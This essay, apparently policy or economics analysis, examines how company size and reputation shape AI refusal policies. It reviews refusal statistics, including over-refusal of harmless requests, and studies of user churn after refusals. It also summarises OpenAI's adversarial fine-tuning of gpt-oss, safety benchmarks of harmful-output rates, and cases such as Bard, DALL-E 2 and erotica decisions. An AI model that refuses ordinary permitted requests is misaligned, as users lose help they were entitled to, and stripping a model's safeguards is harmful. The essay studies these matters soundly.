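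OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology material from the training data for its gpt-oss models and had taught them to refuse dangerous requests. Assuming that somebody would undo the refusals, its researchers retrained private copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, making one as capable as possible at harmful biology and another at hacking. Neither reached the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High", even with the company's own training methods. The researchers also compared the biology version with existing open models. On most tests, at least one of those models came close to it without any retraining, so OpenAI concluded that its release would add little to what people could already do.

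After the release, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new faults in the models (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). Those findings could improve later models, but OpenAI couldn't use them to repair copies people had already downloaded.

OpenAI had a reason to be stricter with an open model than with ChatGPT, because it had only one chance to get the model right. A small company would have the same reason. The delay is also weak evidence of concern for reputation, because the tests covered weapons and hacking, where a company might be careful simply to prevent deaths. Large companies do have an advantage in testing, since few startups could pay researchers to attack their own model at this scale.

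### Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Mistral took almost the opposite approach when it was small. In September 2023, five months after its founding, it released its first model by posting a download link on social media, and it told users that the model had no moderation mechanism. Reporters soon showed that the model would answer dangerous questions, but investors still valued the company at about €2 billion that December. Mistral seems to have lost little by being permissive, and this openness probably helped it get noticed.

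DeepSeek has had more trouble over its own chatbot than over its model weights. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked the chatbot, and Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek's services from government devices, mainly because of worries about data going to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told US senators in May 2025 that Microsoft employees weren't allowed to use the DeepSeek app. But Microsoft was willing to offer the same model, R1, through its own cloud, where it controlled the computers and had run its own safety checks.

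Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, published in July 2025, requires very large commercial users to display the model's name in their products. A company that feared blame for products it didn't control would presumably prefer to stay anonymous. A company that wants its name on other people's products might also train its model to be cautious, but the evidence from the biology test is mixed. Kimi refused many requests, while Llama 3.3 refused almost none, even though Meta's license for Llama 3 also requires credit.

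### Open models from large and small companies

Companies that release open-weight models still differ in size, so comparing only these models removes the difference in release method but not the difference in size. ADL's *The Safety Divide* tested 17 such models, mostly from large companies. ADL wrote ten prompts and sent each to every model ten times, for 1,700 answers. One prompt asked for an argument that the Holocaust didn't happen, and another for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops.

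ADL gave each model a "guardrail score" out of 100, a weighted average of how often it refused, how often it avoided harmful content and how often it avoided evasion. Giving the information after a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only" counted as evasion. Refusals counted for more on the most dangerous prompts.

Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 and Google's Gemma 3 scored 57, the lowest of all, although both companies are enormous. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99, partly because it refused nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of its results. Among the other open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 produced harmful content least often, in 5% of its answers, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models produced it most often. ADL also tested two closed OpenAI models for comparison, and the open Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-5, which scored 75, but lower than GPT-4o, which scored 94.

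The scores are rough. ADL's program searched for words such as "weapon" and "racist", so it could mistake a rebuttal of racism for harmful content, although people also reviewed some answers. GPT-5's low score may partly reflect its tendency to give a limited answer where GPT-4o refused. ADL warns that the sample isn't representative. ADL also tested the models without retraining them, so the scores apply to the models as released, not to what someone could turn them into.

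The comparison has especially little evidence about small companies. The model that refused least was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, which gave partly nonsensical answers. DeepSeek made it by retraining one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its behavior is weak evidence of how cautious a small company is, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek or Alibaba should answer for it.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and pictures. Many of its 6,802 test cases combine harmless-looking parts into a harmful whole, such as an innocent photo with an innocent instruction to edit it. Three AI judges rated the results, and their average ratings closely matched those of human reviewers. The researchers found no sign of a working safety filter in any open model they tested. They ran the models with the makers' published code, so the results reflect what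 a person who downloads one would get, though the makers' own websites may have filters.

The table gives the share of tests that ended in harmful output, for two of the seven kinds of task.

| Model | Maker | Harmful pictures from a text request | Harmful text from a text request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | OpenAI | 26% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 (closed) | Google | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen-Image and Qwen2.5-VL | Alibaba, very large | 73% | 49% |
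| BAGEL | ByteDance, very large | 67% | 55% |
| SEED-X | Tencent, very large | 58% | 45% |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek, much smaller | 64% | 50% |
| Show-o2 | A university laboratory in Singapore | 66% | 54% |
| OmniGen2 | A research institute in Beijing | 56% | 44% |

The closed models did better on these tasks, but among open models the maker's size made no visible difference. Alibaba's image model produced harmful results more often than DeepSeek's. Of the models from the two research groups, Show-o2 fell within the large companies' range and OmniGen2 fell just below it.

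A model can produce few harmful images because it fails to follow instructions, rather than because it is careful. When asked to combine two pictures, the open models produced harmful results 28% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the closed ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often failed to understand the instruction.

Many of these models also share parts, so they are not fully independent examples. The first Show-o, built on a small Microsoft language model, produced harmful text in 16% of tests. Show-o2, which the same developers built on Alibaba's Qwen, did so in 54%. Lee and colleagues think Qwen may be part of the reason, though Show-o2 is also a more capable model. When a small group builds on a large company's open model, it may inherit that company's choices about what to refuse.

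Neither test supports the idea that large companies publish stricter open models than small ones do. Results for the open models in the biology test were also mixed.

### Card companies, hosts and app stores

A small service with little reputation of its own still depends on companies with reputations to protect. Mastercard's rules forbid merchants from using its network for sales that are illegal or could damage Mastercard's brand. Banks and payment processors enforce these rules and can cut off a merchant that refuses to comply.

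Civitai, a website where people share image models and small add-ons that change their output, has had to deal with several such companies. In December 2023, the cloud company OctoML stopped working with Civitai after 404 Media published internal documents in which OctoML staff worried that some images made through the site might count as child sexual abuse material.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some other subjects, and put new limits on images of real people. Its card processor left the following month anyway. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, blamed payment companies for treating sites with AI-made adult images as high-risk even when the images are legal. Civitai then banned all models designed to imitate real people, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe.

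The models remained available after the card processor removed them from one well-known website and ended its own connection with them. Anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models, many of them imitating famous women, to Hugging Face. Civitai turned to other ways of taking payment, including cryptocurrency.

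A July 2025 dispute over video games separates reputation from law more clearly than the Civitai case, in which some of the images were probably illegal. The game store Steam removed some adult games after complaints from payment companies. Valve, which owns Steam, said processors had cited Mastercard's rule on brand damage and rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game. Mastercard denied that it had judged any game or required restrictions on lawful ones. Processors may therefore be stricter than Mastercard asks, since they would rather lose one merchant than risk a dispute with it.

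Hosts of models can act in the same way. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board full of racist abuse, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. A cloud company has more power over a service that runs on its computers because it can take the service offline, as Amazon did to the social network Parler in 2021.

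App stores seem readier to use this power against small services than large ones. Apple removed several little-known apps for making nude pictures of people in April 2024, after 404 Media sent it examples. In January 2026, Apple and Google left X and Grok in their stores despite the senators' request. Removing X would have angered a great many users and started a public fight with Elon Musk, while few people would notice an obscure app's removal. A startup with no reputation to protect may therefore have to follow stricter rules than a famous company that does the same thing.

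## What refusals cost a company and how they help new entrants

The earlier cost comparison used an invented figure for the users a filter drives away, and no developer appears to have published a real one. Outside researchers have come close by measuring how people judge a refusal shown beside another answer, and whether people keep talking to a chatbot that has just refused them.

### Votes against refusals

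Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these contests. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program to sort the rest. The program separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or decency, from technical ones, where the model can't do what was asked, such as look up today's gold price.

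Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their contests against ordinary answers.

Voters were a little more forgiving of ethical refusals when OpenAI's moderation program had flagged the request. These refusals won 11% of the time, compared with 7% when the request hadn't been flagged. But 70% of ethical refusals were to requests the program hadn't flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and many of those look like over-refusals.

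Longer refusals did better than curt ones, and answers that raised an ethical concern but then helped anyway won 27% of their contests against ordinary answers. A developer can therefore keep a warning and lose far fewer votes than it would by refusing. However, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used votes from the same website and found that people strongly dislike tentative answers.

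Voting against a model that refuses is different from leaving the company's service. The voter already has the other model's answer on the screen, doesn't know which company's model refused, and has no subscription to cancel. A ChatGPT subscriber whose request is refused has to decide whether to open another service, and may reword the request or forget about it instead.

Ethical refusals were also rare, making up only 2.7% of the answers. After allowing for which models were competing and how long their answers were, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points. Replacing all of these refusals with ordinary answers would therefore raise the average win rate by about one percentage point. This average obscures differences between users. An accountant may never get a refusal, but a novelist who writes violent scenes may get one every day, and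 users like the novelist matter most here.

### Whether people leave the conversation

Chat logs show what users do after each reply, but simply comparing refused and answered conversations overstates how many users leave because of a refusal. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get, so the comparison counts some departures that would have happened anyway.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in how models write. The same model can refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil it in the next. In one log, ten conversations began with the same request for an episode of an imaginary series based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotizes her cousin to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once. Chance determined which conversation got the episode, much as random assignment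 does in an experiment.

Most requests don't have exact copies, so Kireyev also matches requests that are close in meaning and in riskiness, and leaves out those with no sign of risk. He then estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an ordinary answer. E is the average, and T = 1 limits it to conversations in which the model refused.

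Nobody can observe what a refused user would have done after an answer, so a statistical model predicts it from similar conversations. For one of the refused *Encanto* requests, it predicted a 29% chance of another message. The user sent nothing, so that conversation counts as a loss of 29 percentage points. Answered conversations are used to correct errors in the predictions, and those most like the refused ones get the most weight. The average loss for this version of GPT-4 Turbo was 13.4 percentage points, which is large given that between 36% and 41% of its users sent another message after an ordinary answer.

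Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, which gave 19 combinations of a model and a set of users. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal cut the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these, and had no clear effect in the other six. The table shows examples of both results.

| Model and users | Change in the chance of another message | Clear effect? |
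|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky requests | −17.4 points | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky requests | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky requests | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general users | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, users chosen for risky requests | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini, general users | −1.0 | No |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky requests | +8.2 | No |

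The two GPT-4o rows describe the same model, so the effect of a refusal depends partly on who receives it. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo is positive, but users who send another message after a refusal aren't always satisfied. Of the non-blank messages that followed its refusals, 78% repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Many users also sent blank messages to make the model try again. Some of these people were probably annoyed, but they count as having stayed under this method.

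Kireyev's correction for risky requests greatly changes the estimated effect of refusals. The simple comparison suggested that Koala, an early open model, lost 21 points because of refusals, but the corrected estimate was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The method works worst on the strictest models. Llama 2 refused 68% of the risky requests in one log, which left too few answered requests to compare with the refused ones. The logs also cover older models, the newest of which is GPT-4.1 mini from 2025, and the two websites attracted enthusiasts and testers who used the models for free. Kireyev warns against applying his figures to ordinary consumer products.

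Above all, he measured only whether people continued a single conversation. A user who stops after a refusal may come back an hour later with a different question, and one who continues with an angry reply may cancel the next week. Nobody has yet linked refusals to cancellations in public data. As a rough guide to scale, if a chatbot refused 3% of conversations and each refusal lowered the chance of continuing by 10 percentage points, three conversations in every thousand would end early because of refusals. A company could easily tolerate that unless the same people were refused every time and a competitor offered to serve them.

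### How strictness could let a newcomer in

New AI companies usually have less data than established ones, which ought to make their models worse. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate that if the incumbent has to be more careful about safety, a newcomer can compete with less data than the incumbent has, and sometimes far less.

In the economic model, an AI system is a formula that turns an input into a number. One ideal formula, β₁, gives the most useful output for every input, and another, β₂, gives the safest. Each company labels a share α of its N training examples with the most useful output and the rest with the safest, then fits a single formula to all of them.

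A company's performance loss is the average squared distance between its outputs and the most useful ones, and its safety loss is the average squared distance between its outputs and the safest ones. A company suffers reputational damage if its safety loss exceeds a limit, which is lower for the incumbent than for the entrant. Each company makes its system as useful as it can within its limit, and all users then choose the more useful system.

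Suppose first that the incumbent has unlimited data. Its fitted formula is a blend, αβ₁ + (1 − α)β₂. If L is the average squared distance between the useful and safe outputs, then

performance loss = (1 − α)² × L

safety loss = α² × L

If L is 1 and the incumbent's safety limit is 0.81, the incumbent can label at most 90% of its examples with the useful output, because 0.9² is 0.81. That leaves it with a performance loss of 0.1², or 0.01, that more data can't reduce.

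An entrant with no safety limit labels everything with the useful output. Its performance loss falls in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is its number of examples. Jagadeesan and colleagues set ν at 0.34, an estimate from real language models. Ignoring constants, the entrant catches up when N^(−0.34) equals 0.01, which takes about 760,000 examples. The entrant needs more data if the incumbent gives up less performance for safety. If the incumbent had to give only 5% of its labels to safety instead of 10%, the entrant would need about 45 million examples.

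Real incumbents have large but finite amounts of data. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in this case, the amount of data an entrant needs grows in proportion to the incumbent's data raised to a power, and that this power falls in three steps.

| Incumbent's data | Power | Effect on the entrant if the incumbent's data grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | Needs 10 times as much |
| Middling | 0.75 | Needs about 5.6 times as much |
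| Very large | 0 | Needs no more than before |

With little data, the incumbent's main problem is the shortage itself, and the safety labels barely hurt. In the middle range, it has to avoid fitting the safety labels too closely, so extra data helps it less. Its loss falls in proportion to N^(−ν/(ν+1)), or roughly N^(−0.25), while the entrant's still falls as N^(−0.34). Setting the two equal gives

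N(entrant) = N(incumbent)^(1/(ν+1))

and 1/1.34 is about 0.75. With a very large amount of data, the incumbent is stuck at the loss its safety limit imposes, as in the example with unlimited data.

Ignoring constants, an entrant needs 10⁹ data points, a thousandth as many, to match an incumbent in the middle range with 10¹². This overstates the entrant's advantage, because the full formula multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how much performance the incumbent gives up. If the useful and safe outputs are unrelated, an incumbent with 10¹² points is in the middle range only when that factor is between about 20 and 1,000. The entrant would then need between 20 billion points and the full trillion, or at least a fiftieth of the incumbent's data. Jagadeesan and colleagues also point out that the middle range is fairly narrow.

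The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly if it has a safety limit of its own. The amount of data it needs then depends on the gap between the losses the two companies would have with unlimited data. Halving a wide gap multiplies that amount by about 8, and halving a narrower one multiplies it by about 15. If the two limits were the same, no finite amount of data would let the entrant match an incumbent with unlimited data.

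### Does safety make a model worse at everything?

In this model, each safety label makes the incumbent's system slightly less useful on every request. Real safety training can have a similar effect. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became less capable after being trained to follow people's intentions, partly because they hedged too much.

Many restrictions affect only certain subjects. A filter that blocks questions about weapons doesn't change the same model's answers about tax. Claude refuses a great deal, so it is a useful test of whether strictness makes a model worse at everything. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, though only 7% of people used it as their main assistant overall.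 If strictness made a model worse at everything, Claude should have struggled to compete on coding. A permissive entrant can expect to win the requests that Claude refuses, which are a much smaller market than all AI use.

For some AI models, usefulness and safety also conflict less than the theory requires. Grok 4.20, for example, refused the clearly harmful biology requests but answered nearly all of the harmless ones. In the economic model, an entrant needs more data when the useful and safe outputs are closer together.

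The assumption that entrants face a looser limit has mixed support. Some laws and most press attention fall mainly on large developers, but business customers, card companies and app stores can be at least as strict with small ones. The refusal tests also don't show that entrants' models consistently refuse less than large developers' models.

Besides data, an entrant needs computing power, engineers and customers who have heard of it. Every user in the model picks whichever system is better overall, so the model omits users who stay with a system out of habit and companies that are best at one task. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave open whether an entrant could survive in the long run. An entrant that succeeded by being permissive would attract more scrutiny as it grew, and by their reasoning its limit would then tighten.

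### Competition for risky requests

A narrower version of the argument doesn't assume that safety harms every answer. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how people choose between models when some may refuse. The closed models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more. Their strictness let weaker open models compete for risky requests, which made the market less concentrated. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that forcing every model to follow the same moderation rules could increase concentration in favor of the closed models.

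Suppose people make 100 requests, and prefer the closed model's answer 80% of the time when both models answer. If both answer every request, the open model gets 20 of them. If the closed model refuses five, the open model gets those five plus 20% of the other 95, for a total of 24. A law that made both models refuse those five, or made both answer them, would return the open model to 20% of the requests that get answered. The open model gains from the difference between the two models' rules, so a uniform rule, strict or lax, removes that gain.

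The London School of Economics repository has only this study's abstract, which doesn't estimate how large these effects are. They may be small, since few answers in Pasch's data were ethical refusals. The shares also come from votes, so they leave out prices, habit and advertising. LMArena voters are shown the rival's answer automatically, whereas a user who is refused elsewhere has to know about the permissive model and make the effort to open it.

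### Do refused users have far to go?

Many people already have a second assistant. Zou, at Profound, found that four in five users had tried a second assistant, and that 43% used different main assistants for different tasks. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed technology enthusiasts in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* and found that 82% had used two or more assistants in the previous six months.

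This makes a refusal less inconvenient for the user, who can take that one request elsewhere in seconds. It may also cost the company less, because the user doesn't need to leave for good. A person who writes office documents with ChatGPT and crude jokes with Grok may keep paying for ChatGPT.

Zou's figures are consistent with this. The table shows the share of AI users who had used each assistant in the past month, the share who used it as their main assistant, and the share of its users who had a paid plan.

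| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users on a paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 32% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 18% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 28% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 34% |
| Grok | 20% | 2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 1% | 20% |

One in five users had recently tried Grok, but fewer than one in ten of them made it their main assistant, compared with about one in five of those who had tried Claude. Permissiveness seems to attract people for particular requests more than for everyday use, although the survey didn't ask Grok's users why they preferred another assistant.

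Awan and colleagues asked people why they chose each service. Content policy was the strongest reason for using Grok, and Grok's users rated it as more important than users of any other service did. Only 26 Grok users answered, so this result is only suggestive. When the researchers asked everyone what frustrated them most about AI chatbots, 15% of the 170 answers concerned censorship, second to invented facts at 22%. The censorship complaints were mainly about ChatGPT and Claude.

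Yet ChatGPT and Claude also had two of the three highest satisfaction scores, at about 3.8 out of 5, while Grok scored 3.5. Fourteen people in the survey had switched to Claude as their main assistant, and six had switched to Grok. The people who minded Claude's refusals most may have left before the survey, which would raise its score. Still, people who complain about an assistant's refusals don't always stop using it.

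Habit and stored information discourage people from switching assistants. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), people moved between assistants to suit the task or to check facts. But one of them stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had information about his love of birds, and teaching another assistant would have been too much work. An entrant has to offer enough to outweigh this, and writing one joke that another assistant refuses to write probably isn't enough.

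Businesses also add AI suppliers more readily than they drop them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites surveys in which only 11% of teams changed AI provider in a year, while the share of large organizations using three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built an internal service for more than 200,000 employees so it could switch between outside models. Entrants can therefore win customers who keep their existing suppliers, but they may not get much business from them. Caoui cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that most firms still send the vast majority of their requests to one model.

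OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through a single connection. Switching models takes very little work, so open models should do well if refusals or high prices are driving developers away from closed ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well.

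A student paper by Lisk (2026), *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, examined how developers on OpenRouter responded to price changes between August 2025 and February 2026. When a closed product became 10% more expensive, use of a typical closed rival rose by about 1.3%, but use of a typical open rival rose by less than 0.1%. Open products likewise competed mostly with each other. Developers might respond differently to refusals than to prices. But if they treat open and closed models as poor substitutes for each other, an open-weight entrant can't count on winning a closed rival's dissatisfied customers.

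*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that open and closed models both held significant shares. It concluded that the first model to solve a real problem for its users tends to keep them, because they build their work around it. A permissive model could attract and keep people whose work other models refuse, such as writers of adult fiction. For most other customers, another model has probably solved the problem already.

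### Strict companies that sell well

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that refuses a lot and still grows very fast. Fortune reported in November that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive contracts for computing power.

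xAI is a natural comparison, because its models refuse much less. Working backwards from the growth rates in Fortune's report, Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter was about $4.7 billion, nearly six times that of SpaceX's whole AI unit. OpenAI, whose models also refuse more than xAI's, sells far more than that unit too.

Anthropic might have earned even more with fewer refusals, so these figures don't show that refusals are free. Axios credited Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on business customers. Much of what those customers buy is programming help, which seldom involves questions about politicians or toxins. Still, the comparison suggests that refusals cost a developer much less than being worse at coding would.

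Anthropic also fits poorly with the theory that incumbents' strictness lets entrants in, because it started after OpenAI, with a stricter model, and took customers from it. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, ran the survey and isn't a neutral source, but Anthropic's later revenue is consistent with the result.

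Caution may even have helped to sell Claude. In Zou's survey, 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness put Claude higher. Among Claude's users, 76% placed it in their top three, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. The gap could also arise because people who already trusted Anthropic were more likely to try Claude and keep using it. Either way, most of its users trust it despite its refusals.

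Permissive models can sell well too. Google's models refuse relatively little, and Gemini is the main assistant of a quarter of American users. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini came from ChatGPT. They may have switched for other reasons, such as price or Gemini's links to Google's other products. But a ChatGPT user who is tired of refusals doesn't have to look for a startup, because one of the largest companies in the world offers a more permissive alternative.

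## How large developers respond when rivals permit more

A large company whose rival permits more can copy the rival, or keep its own rules and accept losing some users. It can also relax its rules only for customers it has checked, or announce in advance that its caution depends on what other companies do. Large AI developers have tried all four since 2022.

### Google holds back LaMDA, then hurries out Bard

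Google had a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021, and warned that people could misuse it and that it might repeat biased or misleading information. In August 2022 it let consumers try a limited version through an app called AI Test Kitchen. That November, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, said it wouldn't be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI text without any controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

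When Jeff Dean cited "reputational risk" in December, he gave Google's employees other reasons as well. Newsio reported that he said chatbots "can make stuff up" and that accuracy matters a great deal in anything like a search engine. He also said Google was "absolutely looking" to put the technology into real products, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a lot for 2023. Google might therefore have launched a chatbot that year even without ChatGPT.

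Google moved faster after ChatGPT's release. By late January 2023, it had declared a "code red" over AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Google also told one AI team in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. It announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, on February 6 and opened it to people in the United States and Britain on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

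In terms of the earlier cost comparison, ChatGPT raised C, the business a company loses by being careful. Google lost very little business by holding LaMDA back while nobody else offered a good chatbot. Once millions of people were asking ChatGPT questions they might have typed into Google, caution put the search business at risk. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she thought Google had been slow because it had too little to gain from a release to risk its reputation, and that it might now see a threat to its core business. If she is right, Google had as much reputation to lose as before but a better reason to risk it.

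As an incumbent, Google probably had reasons to wait besides its reputation. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and it could make Google more liable if the answer is harmful or copied. But some Google employees told the newspaper that fear of bad publicity had kept advanced technology from ever becoming a product, so Dean's explanation wasn't just an excuse for being late.

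Meta released a cautious chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT came out, but few people cared. It changed the subject if a user asked about religion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". It may also have been a weaker product, since OpenAI had spent two years improving its models with people's ratings of their answers. The caution didn't keep Meta out of trouble either, because BlenderBot still made racist comments. After ChatGPT's success, Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products.

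Google loosened access to its chatbot much more than limits on what it would say. It released Bard to the public quickly, but a year later Bard's successor, Gemini, still refused half of the controversial questions in Gizmodo's test. Hurrying also hurt the company, since Bard's mistake about a telescope and the fall in Alphabet's shares came two days after the announcement.

### OpenAI ends the waiting list for DALL-E 2

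A few months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI was the cautious company in another market. Its DALL-E 2 model made pictures from written descriptions, and at first only a small group of people could use it. Then Stability AI, a London startup, published the weights of a rival model, Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion came with a filter against sexual images, but anyone running the model could switch the filter off.

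| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 6 | OpenAI announces DALL-E 2 and opens a waiting list |
| Mid-July | Midjourney, another small company, opens its image service to the public |
| July 20 | OpenAI starts inviting a million people from the waiting list and begins to charge for extra images |
| August 22 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion |
| September 19 | OpenAI lets users upload and edit pictures of real faces, which it had banned |
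| September 28 | OpenAI ends the waiting list |

Competition from Stable Diffusion probably affected when OpenAI dropped its waiting list more than the decision to drop it. OpenAI dropped the list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release, but it had begun letting in large numbers of people a month before that release. OpenAI's explanation was that it had learned from early users and improved its filters against sexual and violent images. It also had a financial reason, because once it charged for images, the waiting list kept out paying customers.

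OpenAI changed its rule on faces but kept its other main content rules. DALL-E 2 still refused sexual, violent and political images, although people could make all of these with Stable Diffusion. As with Bard, competition seems to have affected who could use the model more than what they could ask for.

A permissive rival may have little effect on a large company until it threatens something the company already sells. Google showed its image generator, Imagen, in May 2022 but didn't open it to the public when Stable Diffusion, a similar, free generator, appeared that summer. Stable Diffusion threatened none of Google's main businesses. ChatGPT later threatened search, which helps to explain why Google then hurried.

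### Erotica at xAI, OpenAI and Microsoft

Adult content is a harder case for a large company, because many people want it and many others would be angry at the company for supplying it. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to Grok for paying subscribers. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime-style woman who can appear in lingerie. OpenAI at first presented itself as the company that wouldn't do this. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman in August for an example of a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, he answered that OpenAI hadn't put a sexbot in ChatGPT.

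Two months later, on October 14, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many others, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults", according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. He didn't mention rivals in this explanation. 404 Media suspected that OpenAI was acting out of a need for money, since it was reportedly making large losses. A competitor was already serving the same demand with Grok's companions, but the public record doesn't show how much that mattered to OpenAI.

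Microsoft refused to follow OpenAI in allowing erotica. On October 23 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, said, "That's just not a service we're going to provide", and added that other companies would build it. The reputation explanation predicts this refusal from a company that sells Windows and Office to employers and schools. Microsoft also had little to lose by refusing. Few people use its Copilot as their main assistant, so it had few users to lose, and its large stake in OpenAI meant it could have shared in the profits from ChatGPT's erotica without offering any under its own name.

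OpenAI missed the December launch date for the feature, and in March 2026 it postponed the launch again to work on more important things, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The Financial Times reported that staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September there was still no launch date and the old limits still applied.

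According to TechSpot, OpenAI said it was concentrating on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app, Sora. This is believable because OpenAI closed Sora in the same week, and Sora did not threaten its reputation the way erotica does. But objections from investors are the kind of pressure that the reputation explanation describes. The scandal over Grok's sexualized images, which broke between the announcement and the retreat, may also have made OpenAI's investors more nervous, though none of these reports shows that it did.

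In October 2025, the positions of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI fitted the reputation explanation. Microsoft had the most other business to protect and refused to offer sexual content. OpenAI had almost no other business and wanted to offer it, and xAI was already selling its companions. The pattern had broken down by the following spring, when OpenAI had backed out and xAI still offered Grok's "Spicy" mode despite now belonging to a rocket company. Meta's permissive rules on romantic chats had never fitted the pattern.

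### One model with two sets of rules

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one model that Anthropic released under two names on November 9, 2026. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks, describes filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and allows exemptions for "trusted users". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also includes limiting access to trusted people, as one of three ways to stop malicious users from causing a disaster with a model. The other two are training the model to refuse and watching for misuse so that the developer can step in early.

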